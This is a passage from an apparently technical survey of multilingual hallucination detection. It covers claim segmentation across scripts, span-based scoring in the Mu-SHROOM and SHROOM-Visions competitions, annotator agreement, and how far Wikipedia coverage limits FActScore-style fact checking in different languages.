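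A later method avoids the inference model. In *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), Dentan, Canesse and colleagues counted which tokens appear next to each other on Wikipedia. Tokens such as "699" and "499" tend to have the same neighbours, which suggests that they are competing answers rather than two ways of saying the same thing. The new method added 5.6% to the generation time, while CCP added at least 46% for comparable results. CCP kept a small lead in ROC-AUC, but the new method was more precise on the claims it ranked as most suspicious. Although Wikipedia exists in hundreds of languages, they tested the method only in the original four languages because it relied on the MUCH segmenter.

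Dentan and colleagues limited their segmenter to four languages because these have similar stopwords and punctuation, so it can handle them all without first detecting the language. They write that adding Chinese, Arabic or Russian would be valuable but would make the segmenter more complex.

### One sentence in six languages

The table shows how the segmenter's rules would divide translations of the Clovis sentence if someone added stopwords for each language. This illustration follows from the published pseudo-code and the word splitter's source code and is not a result from MUCH.

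| Language | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| English | The first Carolingian king | was Clovis. |
| Russian | Первым каролингским королём | был Хлодвиг. |
| Arabic | أول ملك كارولنجي | كان كلوفيس. |
| Turkish | İlk Karolenj kralı Clovis'ti. | none |
| Hindi | पहला कैरोलिंगियन राजा क्लोविस था। | none |
| Chinese | 加洛林王朝的第一位国王是克洛维。 | none |

The Russian sentence divides like the English one because Russian puts spaces between words and because Snowball, a collection of word lists for search software, includes был ("was") among its Russian stopwords. But Russian has no articles, so other sentences have fewer stopwords at which to divide them. In English, the false statement "Pepin founded the Merovingian dynasty" becomes "Pepin founded" and "the Merovingian dynasty". The Russian version, Пипин основал династию Меровингов, contains no stopword, so it is not divided. If labellers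 mark only the name of the dynasty as wrong, the same mistake gives an error rate of 50% in English and 100% in Russian.

The Arabic sentence also divides well, provided that the stopword list includes كان ("was"). Sentences with "and" are harder to divide because Arabic attaches "and" to the following word. In English, "Pepin and Clovis were kings" divides into the claims "Pepin", "and Clovis" and "were kings". The Arabic version, كان بيبان وكلوفيس ملكين, remains one claim because "and Clovis" is a single word that is not on any stopword list, and the verb is at the start, where it cannot create a boundary. Read the Docs' *Arabic Stop words* describes a list that includes joined forms such as بأنك, which it breaks into a preposition, "that" and "you". This helps when all the parts are grammatical words, but no list can include "and" in front of every name.

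The word splitter treats an entire Chinese sentence as one word because it finds no spaces or punctuation marks that it recognises. The Chinese full stop (。) is a different character from the Latin one. The splitter would also treat several sentences in a row as one word, so a long answer with one mistake could become a single false claim. The error rate by claim would then equal the error rate by answer.

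Hindi has spaces, but the splitter leaves the danda attached to था ("was"), so it doesn't match the stopword. Separating the danda would not help much, because Hindi puts the verb at the end. The segmenter would produce "first Carolingian king Clovis" and then "was" as a separate claim.

Dividing an answer into claims fails in Turkish even though Turkish uses the Latin alphabet, because "was" is an ending attached to the name, as in *Clovis'ti*. "Non-Latin" therefore describes the problem poorly. Missing spaces, attached words, missing articles, unfamiliar punctuation and a different word order are separate problems. Some of them also occur in Latin script, and Russian has a different alphabet but few of these problems.

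### Finding words and sentences

Chinese, Japanese and Thai need a word segmenter, a program that finds word boundaries where the writing has none. Such programs typically compare the text with a dictionary and use word frequencies or a trained model to choose between possible divisions. A good one would divide the Chinese sentence as follows:

加洛林 / 王朝 / 的 / 第一 / 位 / 国王 / 是 / 克洛维 / 。

If 的 (roughly "of") and 是 ("was") are stopwords, the MUCH rule gives three claims: "Carolingian dynasty", "of first king" and "was Clovis". The wrong name is now in a separate claim, but the sentence has one more claim than in English, so its error rate is 33% instead of 50%.

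The character 的 also occurs inside words such as 目的 ("purpose"), so cutting at every 的 would be simpler but would split some words. Names are a particular risk because dictionaries often lack them. If a word segmenter doesn't recognise 巴尔的摩 (Baltimore), for example, it may treat the 的 as a separate word, and a new claim then begins halfway through the name.

Some text is ambiguous even when every word is in the dictionary:

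- The Chinese phrase 研究生命起源 means "study the origin of life", but its first three characters also form the word for a graduate student.
- The Japanese 東京都 is "Tokyo Metropolis" (東京 + 都), but it also contains 京都, which is Kyoto.
- The Thai ตากลม can mean "round eyes" (ตา + กลม) or "exposed to the wind" (ตาก + ลม).

Even with correct word boundaries, a rule that starts a claim at each grammatical word would need changing for Japanese, which puts many of these words after the phrase they belong to. The rule would attach the subject marker to the next claim. Stopword lists may also be missing. The NLTK lists reproduced in Docs.rs' *stop-words 0.10.0* include Arabic, Chinese and Russian, but not Japanese, Thai or Hindi in Devanagari.

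Another option is to use whole sentences as claims, or at least to split the text into sentences first. Rules can split the text if they include each language's punctuation. Roark and colleagues used a standard rule-based splitter with the settings for each of their 12 South Asian languages. They avoided trained splitters to keep a model's assumptions out of their data.

Abbreviations are harder. The Russian sentence *В 751 г. Пипин стал королём* means "In 751 Pepin became king", and *г.* is short for "year". A splitter without this abbreviation in its data may end the sentence after *г.* and separate Pepin from the date. Wikimedia's *sentencex empowering nlp with multilingual sentence extraction* describes a splitter that has abbreviation data for only about 30 languages. For about 244 languages, it has fallbacks that use the rules of the closest language it includes.

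Thai has no regular sentence-ending mark, and its writers put spaces between phrases as well as sentences. Trained splitters are more useful for Thai because they can work without punctuation. In an example on PyPI, the Python package index, a splitter called SaT divides "This is a test This is another test." after the first "test". However, a sentence can contain several facts, and a trained splitter can misplace a boundary without any visible sign of uncertainty.

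### Identifying the language

A program has to know what language an answer is in before it can choose a stopword list or a word segmenter. Benchmark designers know the language of each question, but a model may answer in a different language or mix two. A live checker may have to identify the language from the answer.

Programs identify widely used languages almost perfectly, but do worse on rare ones. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates how probable a text would be in each language and picks the language with the highest probability. Its best version reached an average F1 score of 0.956 across 1,940 combinations of language and script, compared with 0.944 for fastText, a standard tool. For languages with fewer than 500 training examples, the average was 0.781.

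It is also difficult to identify the language of short texts. On brief, informal sentences in 201 languages, the basic version of the method scored 0.420 and fastText scored 0.160, both after training on a smaller collection. The answers in MUCH average 97 characters, and the claims are even shorter, so it makes sense to identify the language of a whole answer before dividing it.

The script can help identify the language. Text in Thai script is nearly always Thai, while text in Devanagari could be Hindi, Marathi or Nepali. Writing in Latin letters removes this clue, and Roark and colleagues note that different South Asian languages can look similar when written that way. Hindi in Latin letters can also look like English, because "the" often stands for थे ("were") and "me" for में ("in"). A program that mistakes such a text for English will still find stopwords and divide the text, but it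 will be treating Hindi words as English ones.

MUCH uses one stopword list shared across languages. Adding languages to such a list is easier when their scripts differ. A Russian stopword cannot match an English word, because computers store Cyrillic and Latin letters as different characters even when they look identical. Arabic and Persian use largely the same script, so a stopword in one could match a word in the other, just as the German stopword *war* ("was") matches the English noun.

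### Letting a model write the claims

A language model can avoid many of these problems, because it doesn't need spaces, stopword lists or a separate program to identify the language. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 to divide biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian into claims. People then labelled 1,603 of the claims in Chinese, 183 in Arabic, 146 in Russian and 100 in English.

With these labels, CCP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on English text from Vicuna 13B, 0.68 on Russian text from Vikhr 7B, 0.66 on Arabic text from Jais 13B and 0.64 on Chinese text from Yi 6B. The method works to some extent in all four languages. The scores don't show which language is hardest, because a different model wrote each set of biographies, and the choice of model can affect the score a lot. On Arabic text from GPT-4, CCP scored only 0.56, which the team attributes to the small number of false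 claims in that text.

These scores also don't measure how well GPT-4 divided the text. A dividing model can leave out a statement, combine two statements, or correct a mistake in the answer. If an answer names Clovis as the first Carolingian king and the dividing model writes "Pepin", the checker will approve a claim that the answer never made. Such changes are harder to rule out when the model knows the language less well.

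Matching may also be harder in languages where words change form. The Russian phrase отец Хлодвига means "Clovis's father". A self-contained claim about Clovis might use the dictionary form Хлодвиг, which an exact search would not find as a separate word in the original text. The 5% figure for unmatched claims comes from a model that wrote in English, so it may be too low for Russian or Arabic.

*ReClaim*, a Python library from stat-ml, automates some of this work. It produces claims that make sense by themselves and maps them back to the tokens that support them. Another option is to tell the model to insert separators and change nothing else. A program can then detect any rewriting by removing the separators and comparing the result with the original, character by character. However, the claims are fragments again, and the model may still put the boundaries in different places each time.

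### Tokens that hold part of a character

Even when an answer has been divided into claims perfectly, a program can fail at the last step, linking the claims to tokens. UTF-8, the usual encoding for storing text as bytes, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Russian or Arabic letter, and three for a Devanagari, Thai or common Chinese character. For example, the character 洛, from the Chinese name for Clovis, is stored as the bytes E6, B4 and 9B.

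Many language models build their tokens from bytes. Common characters or words usually get their own token, but a rarer character may be split across two or three. If a program converts these tokens to text one at a time, it typically gets a replacement mark (�) for each, because none of them holds the whole character.

This can move the boundaries of claims. Suppose 洛 takes three tokens and a program finds its place in the answer by counting characters. The program counts three replacement marks where the text has one character, so every later position is off by two. In the Clovis sentence, it would start the second claim two characters too early, at 国王 ("king") instead of 是 ("was"). Each further character split this way adds to the error.

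Counting bytes instead avoids this. The 11 characters before 是 take up 33 bytes, so the second claim starts at the 34th byte, regardless of how the model divided the text into tokens. A token can still cross the boundary between claims, because a Chinese token can combine the end of one word with the beginning of the next. In languages with spaces, tokens usually stay within a word. The MUCH rule assigns the whole token to the later claim, so a character from the earlier claim ends up in the later one.

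Partial characters also affect uncertainty methods. Several Chinese characters begin with the same bytes as 洛, so a high probability for the first token doesn't mean that the model gave the name a high probability. The probability of the whole character is the product of the probabilities of all three tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues compare whole words, which they assemble from several tokens if necessary. The Wikipedia method of Dentan and colleagues compares individual tokens. This works for "699" and "499", but fragments of Chinese characters have no meaning, so two of them can't conflict.

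## Marking and scoring the wrong words

An annotator can highlight the wrong words in an answer instead of dividing it into claims. A computer stores each highlighted span as two positions, its start and its end. In "The first Carolingian king was Clovis.", the wrong span, "Clovis", runs from the 32nd character to the 37th.

Marking the wrong words avoids several of the problems with claims. An annotator can mark the name alone in the Arabic وكلوفيس ("and Clovis") or the Turkish *Clovis'ti* ("was Clovis"), and no program has to find word boundaries in Chinese. But annotators need to agree on where each mistake begins and ends, and *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reports that they often don't.

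### How Mu-SHROOM collected its labels

The Mu-SHROOM competition tested span detectors in Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Persian, Spanish and Swedish. For each language, an organiser who knew it well read about 200 Wikipedia pages, or 100 for Basque, Catalan, Czech and Persian. For each page, the organiser wrote one question that had a definite answer on that page.

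The organisers then used 38 open models in total to generate several answers to each question, and chose one answer per question to label. It had to be fluent, relevant and in the right language, and it had to seem to contain a hallucination or be otherwise worth labelling.

At least three people marked each answer, with the Wikipedia page beside it. They were told to highlight the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to correct the answer, and to focus on content words such as names. Vázquez and colleagues chose characters as the unit so that the same instructions would work in every language. Words are a poor unit for Chinese, and tokens vary with the model that wrote the answer.

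Annotators can still disagree about how to apply the rule. Suppose an answer says that Pepin became king in 754 instead of 751. Only the last digit needs changing, so an annotator who follows the rule literally marks "4", while many people would mark the whole year. The two marks share only one of the three characters.

### Intersection over union

The main score in Mu-SHROOM is intersection over union, or IoU. Let G be the set of characters that more than half of the annotators marked, and P the set that the detector marked. Then

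IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|,

which is the number of characters in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. A perfect match scores 1, and marks that don't overlap score 0. If the annotators' majority marked nothing, the detector gets 1 for also marking nothing and 0 otherwise. A detector's score for a language is its average over all the answers.

A one-character error lowers the score more in a script that uses fewer characters per word. If a detector misses the first letter of "Clovis", it marks five of six characters and scores 5/6, or 0.83. If it misses the first character of 克洛维, the same name in Chinese, it scores 2/3, or 0.67, so it loses twice as much. Such errors can happen when a program converts between tokens and characters, or when it locates a wrong fact in the text. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a detector that first identifies the wrong facts and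 then maps them to spans.

Some mistakes lower the score less in Chinese. If a detector marks "was Clovis" instead of "Clovis", it adds four characters, including the space, and scores 6/10. The Chinese word for "was" is a single character, 是, so the same mistake scores 3/4. Missing half of the name would lower the score equally in both languages. The effect of the script depends on the kinds of mistakes a detector makes, so a Chinese score isn't automatically too low.

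IoU also gives long errors more weight. Suppose an answer contains the wrong name "Clovis" and a false phrase of 30 characters. A detector that finds only the phrase scores 30/36, or 0.83, while one that finds only the name scores 6/36, or 0.17. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* uses a score that treats spans equally. Recall is the average share of each actual error that the detector covered, and precision is the average share of each predicted span that was wrong. In this example, both detectors would have a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1.

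### What counts as one character

In Hindi text, "one character" can mean a visible unit or a code point, the unit in which a computer stores text. The Hindi spelling of Clovis, क्लोविस, has three visible units, क्लो (*klo*), वि (*vi*) and स (*s*), but seven code points, four of them in the first unit.

The choice affects the score whenever a detector finds only part of the name:

| Part that the detector misses | IoU by visible unit | IoU by code point |
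|---|---|---|
| क्लो | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| वि | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| स | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Mixing the two ways of counting would be worse. In the Hindi version of the Clovis sentence, पहला कैरोलिंगियन राजा क्लोविस था।, the name takes up visible units 15 to 17. If a labelling tool saved those numbers and a scoring program read them as code points, the label would cover the end of the word for "Carolingian" and the following space, and a detector that marked the name correctly would score 0.

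The Mu-SHROOM instructions define the unit of marking separately only for Chinese, as "character components". This presumably means whole characters, since an annotator can't select part of one with a mouse. For Hindi, the instructions use the word "characters" without defining it. Anyone who reuses the data should check how their software counts characters.

### The rank correlation

IoU treats each character as either wrong or not wrong, even when the annotators disagree about it. Mu-SHROOM's second score takes the disagreement into account. It compares the share of annotators who marked each character as wrong with the detector's probability that the character is wrong. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which ranks the characters by each of these values and measures how closely the two rankings match. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1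 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose all three annotators mark "Clovis", and one also marks "was" and the space after it. The six letters of the name then have a value of 1, the four characters before it have 1/3, and the other 28 characters have 0. The two scores can disagree about a detector in either direction:

- One detector gives these groups probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The order is right, so ρ is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5 it marks nothing, and its IoU is 0.
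- Another detector gives the name a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Its IoU is 1, because the majority marked exactly the name. Its ρ is only 0.82, because it ranks "was" no higher than text that nobody marked.

Both cases occurred in the competition. In English, the HausaNLP team had a ρ of 0.42 but an IoU of only 0.03. In Spanish, the ATLANTIS team came first with an IoU of 0.53, although its ρ was 0.01. Marking every character as wrong gives exactly the same ρ, which suggests that the team gave every character in an answer the same probability.

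### How far annotators agreed

Vázquez and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a version of IoU for several people. They took all the characters that at least one annotator marked, calculated the share of these that each annotator marked, and averaged the shares. Agreement on the test answers was 0.87 in Italian, 0.80 in Hindi, 0.58 in Chinese, 0.51 in Spanish and 0.49 in English.

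These figures depend on the number of annotators. In the example above, where one person also marks "was", agreement among three people is 22/30, or 0.73. With twelve people, only one of whom marks "was", it falls to 76/120, or 0.63. Each person who doesn't mark the extra characters lowers the score, and a larger group is also more likely to include someone who makes an unusual choice.

Italian and Hindi each had three annotators, who marked all the answers. The Spanish test answers had six annotators, while some Chinese answers had up to six and some English answers up to twelve. Agreement in these three languages rose when Vázquez and colleagues recalculated it with fewer annotators per answer, but not by enough to explain the whole difference.

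The annotators' inexperience may explain more of the low agreement. The English and Chinese annotators came from large pools and marked only about 20 answers each, so they had little practice. They were also the only groups without a briefing session. The low agreement in Chinese therefore doesn't show that errors are harder to locate in Chinese characters, especially since agreement was even lower in English.

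### Why the language ranking is misleading

The average detector score was highest in Italian and lowest in Spanish. The table also shows the score for marking every character in every answer as wrong, which requires no knowledge of any language.

| Language | Annotators per answer | Annotator agreement | IoU for marking everything | Average IoU of the teams | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
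| Italian | 3 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Hindi | 3 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| English | up to 12 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | up to 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Spanish | 6 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Marking the whole answer scores an IoU of 0.48 in Chinese and 0.19 in Spanish. These scores equal the average share of an answer that the majority of annotators marked. The share may be higher in Chinese because the models made more mistakes or because the annotators marked longer stretches of text. This larger share puts a detector that marks very little at a disadvantage. Only six teams in Chinese did better than marking everything, and the average team did worse. In Spanish the average team scored 0.12 higher than marking everything, so Spanish is no longer last by this comparison.

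Disagreement between annotators lowers the scores too. If people can't agree where a mistake ends, the majority's choice is partly arbitrary, and no detector can predict it reliably. The four languages with the lowest agreement (English, Spanish, Chinese and Czech) are also the four with the lowest average IoU. Within each language, detectors tended to do better on answers where the annotators agreed more. The correlation was weak in Italian, at 0.16, and highest in Chinese, at 0.37, so agreement is only part of the explanation.

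The test questions and the models that answered them also differed between languages. About 75% of the Hindi questions had no equivalent in any other language, and the Czech questions all came from Wikipedia pages that exist only in Czech. ProjectIndus, a model for Indian languages, wrote 128 of the 150 Hindi test answers and 44 of the 50 labelled examples that teams received in advance. Teams could therefore adjust their detectors to one model's output, which may be one reason for the high scores in Hindi. In Chinese, no model wrote even half of the test answers.

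The detectors also varied between languages, because 41 teams entered the competition in English but only 21 in Catalan. Each language's average therefore covers a different group of teams. Comparing the same team's scores across languages would remove this difference, but not the others.

The scores also don't measure how often models make mistakes in each language, because the organisers chose answers that seemed to contain errors. In Hindi and Italian, the majority marked at least one character in every test answer. In a separate check of 100 random model outputs in each of nine languages, Vázquez and colleagues counted 97 factual errors in Arabic, 96 in Chinese, 70 in Italian, 66 in Spanish and 57 in French. Italian and Spanish have similar counts, although they are at opposite ends of the detection ranking. These counts aren't a fair comparison of the languages either, because they come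 from different models and questions.

### Losing labels in translation

A fairer comparison would use the same answers in every language. The easiest way to get them is to mark the errors in one language and machine-translate the marked text. Researchers also create training data this way, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did for their detector. However, a label records only where an error starts and ends, and translation moves the words. The label on "Clovis" covers characters 32 to 37, but the Chinese sentence has only 16 characters, so the label points past its end.

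A program therefore has to find the wrong words again in the translation. It can do this in several ways, and each can fail:

- It can translate the marked words separately and search for the result. Chinese has two common spellings of Clovis, 克洛维 and 克洛维斯. If the sentence contains the shorter one and the program searches for the longer one, it finds nothing.
- It can put brackets around the marked words before translating. The translation model may then drop the brackets, put them around the wrong words, or translate the sentence differently because of them.
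- It can use a word aligner, a program that pairs each word with its translation. This requires word boundaries in both languages. In Turkish it would pair "Clovis" with the whole of *Clovis'ti*, so the label would also cover the ending.

Sometimes a marked word has no exact equivalent in the translation. If an English answer refers to Pepin as "she", an annotator marks the pronoun, but Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she", so the translation contains no error. A single marked span can also become two. If "not" is wrong in an English sentence, the French translation may express it with *ne* before the verb and *pas* after it.

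A translation model can also leave out text, and any labels in that text would be lost. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, translated answers into French and Italian with a model called NLLB and found that it tended to ignore everything after the first sentence. People then corrected the translations, which raised an automatic quality score for every language pair, for example from 0.80 to 0.85 for English to French.

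Some Mu-SHROOM teams did well with translation. LCTeam translated training data and transferred the labels to other languages. It came second in Chinese, with an IoU of 0.52, but in Finnish and Swedish it did worse than marking the whole answer as wrong. LCTeam also looked up facts in Wikipedia, so its scores don't show how many labels were still correct after the transfer. AILS-NTUA translated the test answers into English and Chinese, and had the best IoU in Czech and Persian. SmurfCat created its own training set, PsiloQA, from Wikipedia.

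For a test set, it is safer to correct the translation and then have people mark it again in the new language. This takes more work, but the labels describe the text the detector will see.

### The same answers in four languages

Mickus and colleagues did this for part of SHEEP, a set of 20,000 answers to questions about photographs in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Models that accept images wrote most of the answers. For the rest, fluent speakers of each language wrote 100 answers with deliberate mistakes. The team machine-translated these into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand, which gave the same 400 answers in each language. Three of the 12 annotators for each language (11 for French) marked each version.

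SHEEP supplied the data for SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition with 27 teams. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the human-written answers and for a random sample of model-written ones. The full test also includes model-written answers that another model selected to balance the error types better.

| | Chinese | English | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
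| Best IoU, full test | 0.534 | 0.487 | 0.515 | 0.490 |
| Best IoU, random model-written answers | 0.579 | 0.444 | 0.487 | 0.476 |
| IoU for marking nothing, random model-written answers | 0.480 | 0.296 | 0.328 | 0.313 |
| Best IoU, human-written answers | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.571 |

On the full test, the best score was higher in Chinese than in English, the reverse of Mu-SHROOM. This doesn't mean that detectors are better at Chinese. The annotators found no error in 25.5% of the Chinese answers, compared with 15.5% of the English ones, and a detector gets a perfect score for marking nothing in such an answer. On the random model-written answers, a program that never marks anything scores 0.480 in Chinese. The 95% confidence intervals for the best system are also wide, running from 0.43 to 0.64 in Chinese and from 0.39 to 0.58 in English.

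The human-written answers allow a better comparison because they have the same content in all four languages and nearly all of them contain an error. On these answers, the best scores in each language are within 0.01 of one another. Evidently, a good detector can locate errors as precisely in Chinese characters as in Latin script. This result covers only the best system in each language, and many weaker systems were less consistent. It also concerns errors that contradict a picture, which a detector can find without knowing facts about the world.

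These scores cannot be compared with those from Mu-SHROOM, because SHROOM-Visions counts a character as wrong if even one annotator marked it. In the earlier example, where one of three annotators also marks "was", a detector that marks only "Clovis" scores 1 under the Mu-SHROOM rule and 0.6 under the SHROOM-Visions rule.

Agreement between annotators also differed between datasets. In Mu-SHROOM, it was lower in Chinese (0.58) than in French (0.81). In SHEEP, which used the same procedure and almost the same number of annotators for each language, Mickus and colleagues found that agreement on model-written answers was highest in Chinese and lowest in French. Agreement in Chinese may have been higher because many of the answers had no errors, and it is easier to agree that an answer has no errors than to agree on exactly where an error starts and ends.

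## Checking claims against sources in other languages

Annotators for Mu-SHROOM had the right Wikipedia page in front of them when they marked errors. An automatic checker has to find the relevant passage itself and then decide whether that passage supports each claim. Its results depend on how well it does both in each language, and on how much the source contains.

### The FActScore method

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method for English biographies that many later tests have adapted. It has four steps:

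1. A language model divides an answer into atomic facts, which are claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program picks the passages of the subject's Wikipedia page that best match each claim.
3. A model judge receives the claim and the passages, and decides whether the passages support it.
4. The program calculates the share of supported claims in each answer and averages the shares over all answers.

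In symbols, let A(y) be the set of claims in an answer y, and C the source. The score of the answer is

f(y) = (1/|A(y)|) × Σ 1[C supports a],

where the sum runs over all claims a in A(y), and 1[…] is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers.

Suppose an answer states that Pepin the Short was a son of Charles Martel and became king of the Franks in 754. The first step splits this into three claims: that Pepin was a son of Charles Martel, that he became king of the Franks, and that he became king in 754. Wikipedia supports only the first two, so the score is 2/3.

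Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, and its score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. An automatic version of the method came within about 2 percentage points of the human scores. A model can raise its score by writing less, so some versions, including the one Chataigner and colleagues used, penalize answers with fewer than ten claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that the original way of extracting claims suits only biographies. VeriScore, a 2024 successor, extracts only verifiable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account.

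The method counts a claim as wrong if the source doesn't mention it. In English this is often reasonable. An actor's page usually lists her major films, so if a film is missing, she probably wasn't in it. For 7 of the 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined closely, the error became clear only from the page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something it would have included if it were true. The same reasoning fails for a page of three paragraphs, which leaves out most of what is true about a person.

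### Which steps fail

*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested the steps separately. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro wrote biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and two native speakers of each language labelled the claims.

Extracting the claims worked worst in Bengali, where GPT-3.5 made 0.58 errors per sentence, compared with 0.25 in Spanish and 0.28 in Arabic. It produced 19 claims that weren't in the text from 175 Bengali sentences, and none from 192 Spanish sentences. GPT-4 made far fewer errors, though still more in Bengali (0.14 per sentence) than in Spanish (0.08). Training can remove this weakness. After Kim and colleagues trained Google's open model Gemma on 42,000 translated examples, it made slightly fewer errors in Bengali (0.22) than in Spanish (0.26).

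Chataigner and colleagues had a different problem at this step. They used Mistral 7B both to extract the claims and to judge them, and for most languages it translated the claims into English without being instructed to. It then had to compare English claims with pages in other languages, such as Korean.

To test the search step, Kim and colleagues machine-translated English claims and Wikipedia passages into eight languages. They measured how often a multilingual search program's top five passages included the passage that had ranked first in the original English test. The figure was 86% in English, 83% in Chinese and Russian, 81% in Arabic, 78% in Hindi and 52% in Bengali. A non-Latin script therefore doesn't make passages much harder to find. Bengali may have done worse because the search program handled the language less well, or because the translations were poorer.

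How a program cuts pages into passages also matters. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) adapted FActScore to Spanish and Danish, and replaced its English tokenizer with a multilingual one. This change would matter even more for Bengali. A tokenizer made for English splits Bengali words into many small tokens, so a passage with a fixed number of tokens holds much less text. Instead of using fixed lengths, *SEEK* (2026) starts a new passage where the topic of a web page changes, which it detects from numerical representations of meaning that work across languages.

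At the third step, GPT-4 accepted too many claims in all three languages, and Gemini Pro too few. Kim and colleagues examined 180 claims on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human labels. In 100 of these cases, the claim was true but the Wikipedia page didn't support it, so GPT-4 had probably relied on its training data. Accepting such a claim is an error if the aim is to measure faithfulness to the page, but not if it is to measure factuality. However, a judge that relies on its training data will also accept falsehoods it learned there. Some methods use no sources, and *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tests such methods in 25 languages.

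### How much the source covers

A poor source distorts the score even if every step works perfectly. Take an answer in Bengali that makes ten claims, all of them true. If the Bengali Wikipedia page covers five of them and the English page covers nine, the same answer scores 50% against one page and 90% against the other. More generally, if a share t of the claims is true, and an error-free source covers a share c of the true ones, then

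score = t × c.

If 80% of the claims in an English answer are true and the English source page covers 90% of those, the answer scores 72% against that page. A Bengali answer with no mistakes scores only 50% if the Bengali source page covers half of its claims.

Kim and colleagues found a real case almost as extreme. For each language, native speakers labelled the claims in biographies of 32 people twice, once using only a Wikipedia page in that language and once using the whole web. The last column of the table is the first figure divided by the second, which estimates c if the web-based labels are correct.

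| Biographies | Supported by the Wikipedia page | Supported by the web | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% | 90% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 75.3% | 82.9% | 91% |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 60.9% | 69.2% | 88% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 57.8% | 82.0% | 70% |

GPT-4 was 27 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish when its claims were checked against Wikipedia, but equally accurate in both when they were checked against the web. Human annotators made all of these labels, so a faulty search program or model judge can't explain the difference. The comparison between languages is still rough, because each language had its own list of people, and because websites can repeat false claims.

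Chataigner and colleagues compared sources on a larger scale, using biographies of 485 people that six models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families wrote in 19 languages. They checked the answers against Wikipedia summaries in the same language and, after translating the answers, against the English summaries. In eight languages with a moderate amount of text online, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Thai and Turkish, answers scored an average of 61.3% against English Wikipedia and 47.8% against Wikipedia in the same language. English answers scored 71.8% and 70.3% in the two set-ups, so the gap to English was 10.5 points with English sources and 22.5 points with local ones. Chinese and Japanese answers also scored much lower against their own Wikipedias than against the English one.

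Coverage may not explain all of this difference, because checking against local pages also required Mistral 7B to work in languages it handles less well. The two set-ups also scored different claims. For the languages with the least text, Mistral 7B extracted an average of 34 claims from the translated answers and 53 from the originals. It was imperfect even in English, typically giving Wikipedia's text a score of 90–100% when checking it against itself. All 485 people have pages in all 19 languages and many are American, so the test provides little evidence about people who are known mainly in one region.

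Wikipedia's coverage can be thin even in a language with a great deal of text. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) presents an English and Chinese test about rivers, natural disasters and car models. It reports English Wikipedia pages for 7,347 car models and Chinese ones for 848. For rivers the numbers were 40,914 and 11,204. Removing stubs, which are pages editors have marked as too short, left only 2,984 of the rivers with Chinese pages. Much Chinese reference text is elsewhere, for example in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, so a checker that uses only Wikipedia misses it.

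### Checking against English sources

Chataigner and colleagues conclude that their best set-up is to ask the question in the original language, translate the answer and check it against English Wikipedia. Answers in all languages are then checked against the same source, which is usually the fullest. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had already used this approach for nine languages. GPT-4 wrote biographies of national leaders, GPT-3.5 translated them, and a version of FActScore checked them. The average score was 61.5% in English, 58.2% in Bengali, 51.5% in Arabic and 48.7% in both Chinese and Korean. In most of the languages, GPT-4 was most accurate about leaders from the Americas.

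Translating answers can introduce errors, just as translating questions can. To measure the effect, Shafayat and colleagues took English biographies that people had already checked, had GPT-4 translate them into the other eight languages, and ran their method on the results. The scores were on average 1.4 points too high for the English originals and 4.0 points too low for the Chinese versions, so going through Chinese lowered their scores by about 5 points. Shafayat and colleagues avoided Google Translate because it didn't keep a person's gender consistent. When it did the translation back into English, the Chinese scores were 8.8 points too low.

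Shafayat and colleagues consider the effect of GPT-3.5's translation small, and the scores correlated about equally well with human scores in every language. But a loss of 5 points is large compared with the 13-point gap they found between English and Chinese. The loss could also be larger in real use, because a text that GPT-4 translated from English may be easier to translate back than one it wrote in Chinese.

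Relying on English sources also loses local facts. Many local politicians have no page on English Wikipedia, so a test that relies on it has to leave them out or count true claims about them as errors. Kim and colleagues compared labels based on English and local Wikipedia with labels based on the whole web. Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia were more reliable than English Wikipedia for well-known local people, but English was better for little-known international figures. Bengali Wikipedia was less reliable than English Wikipedia for every group, including people from the region, so switching to a local Wikipedia can lose even more local facts.

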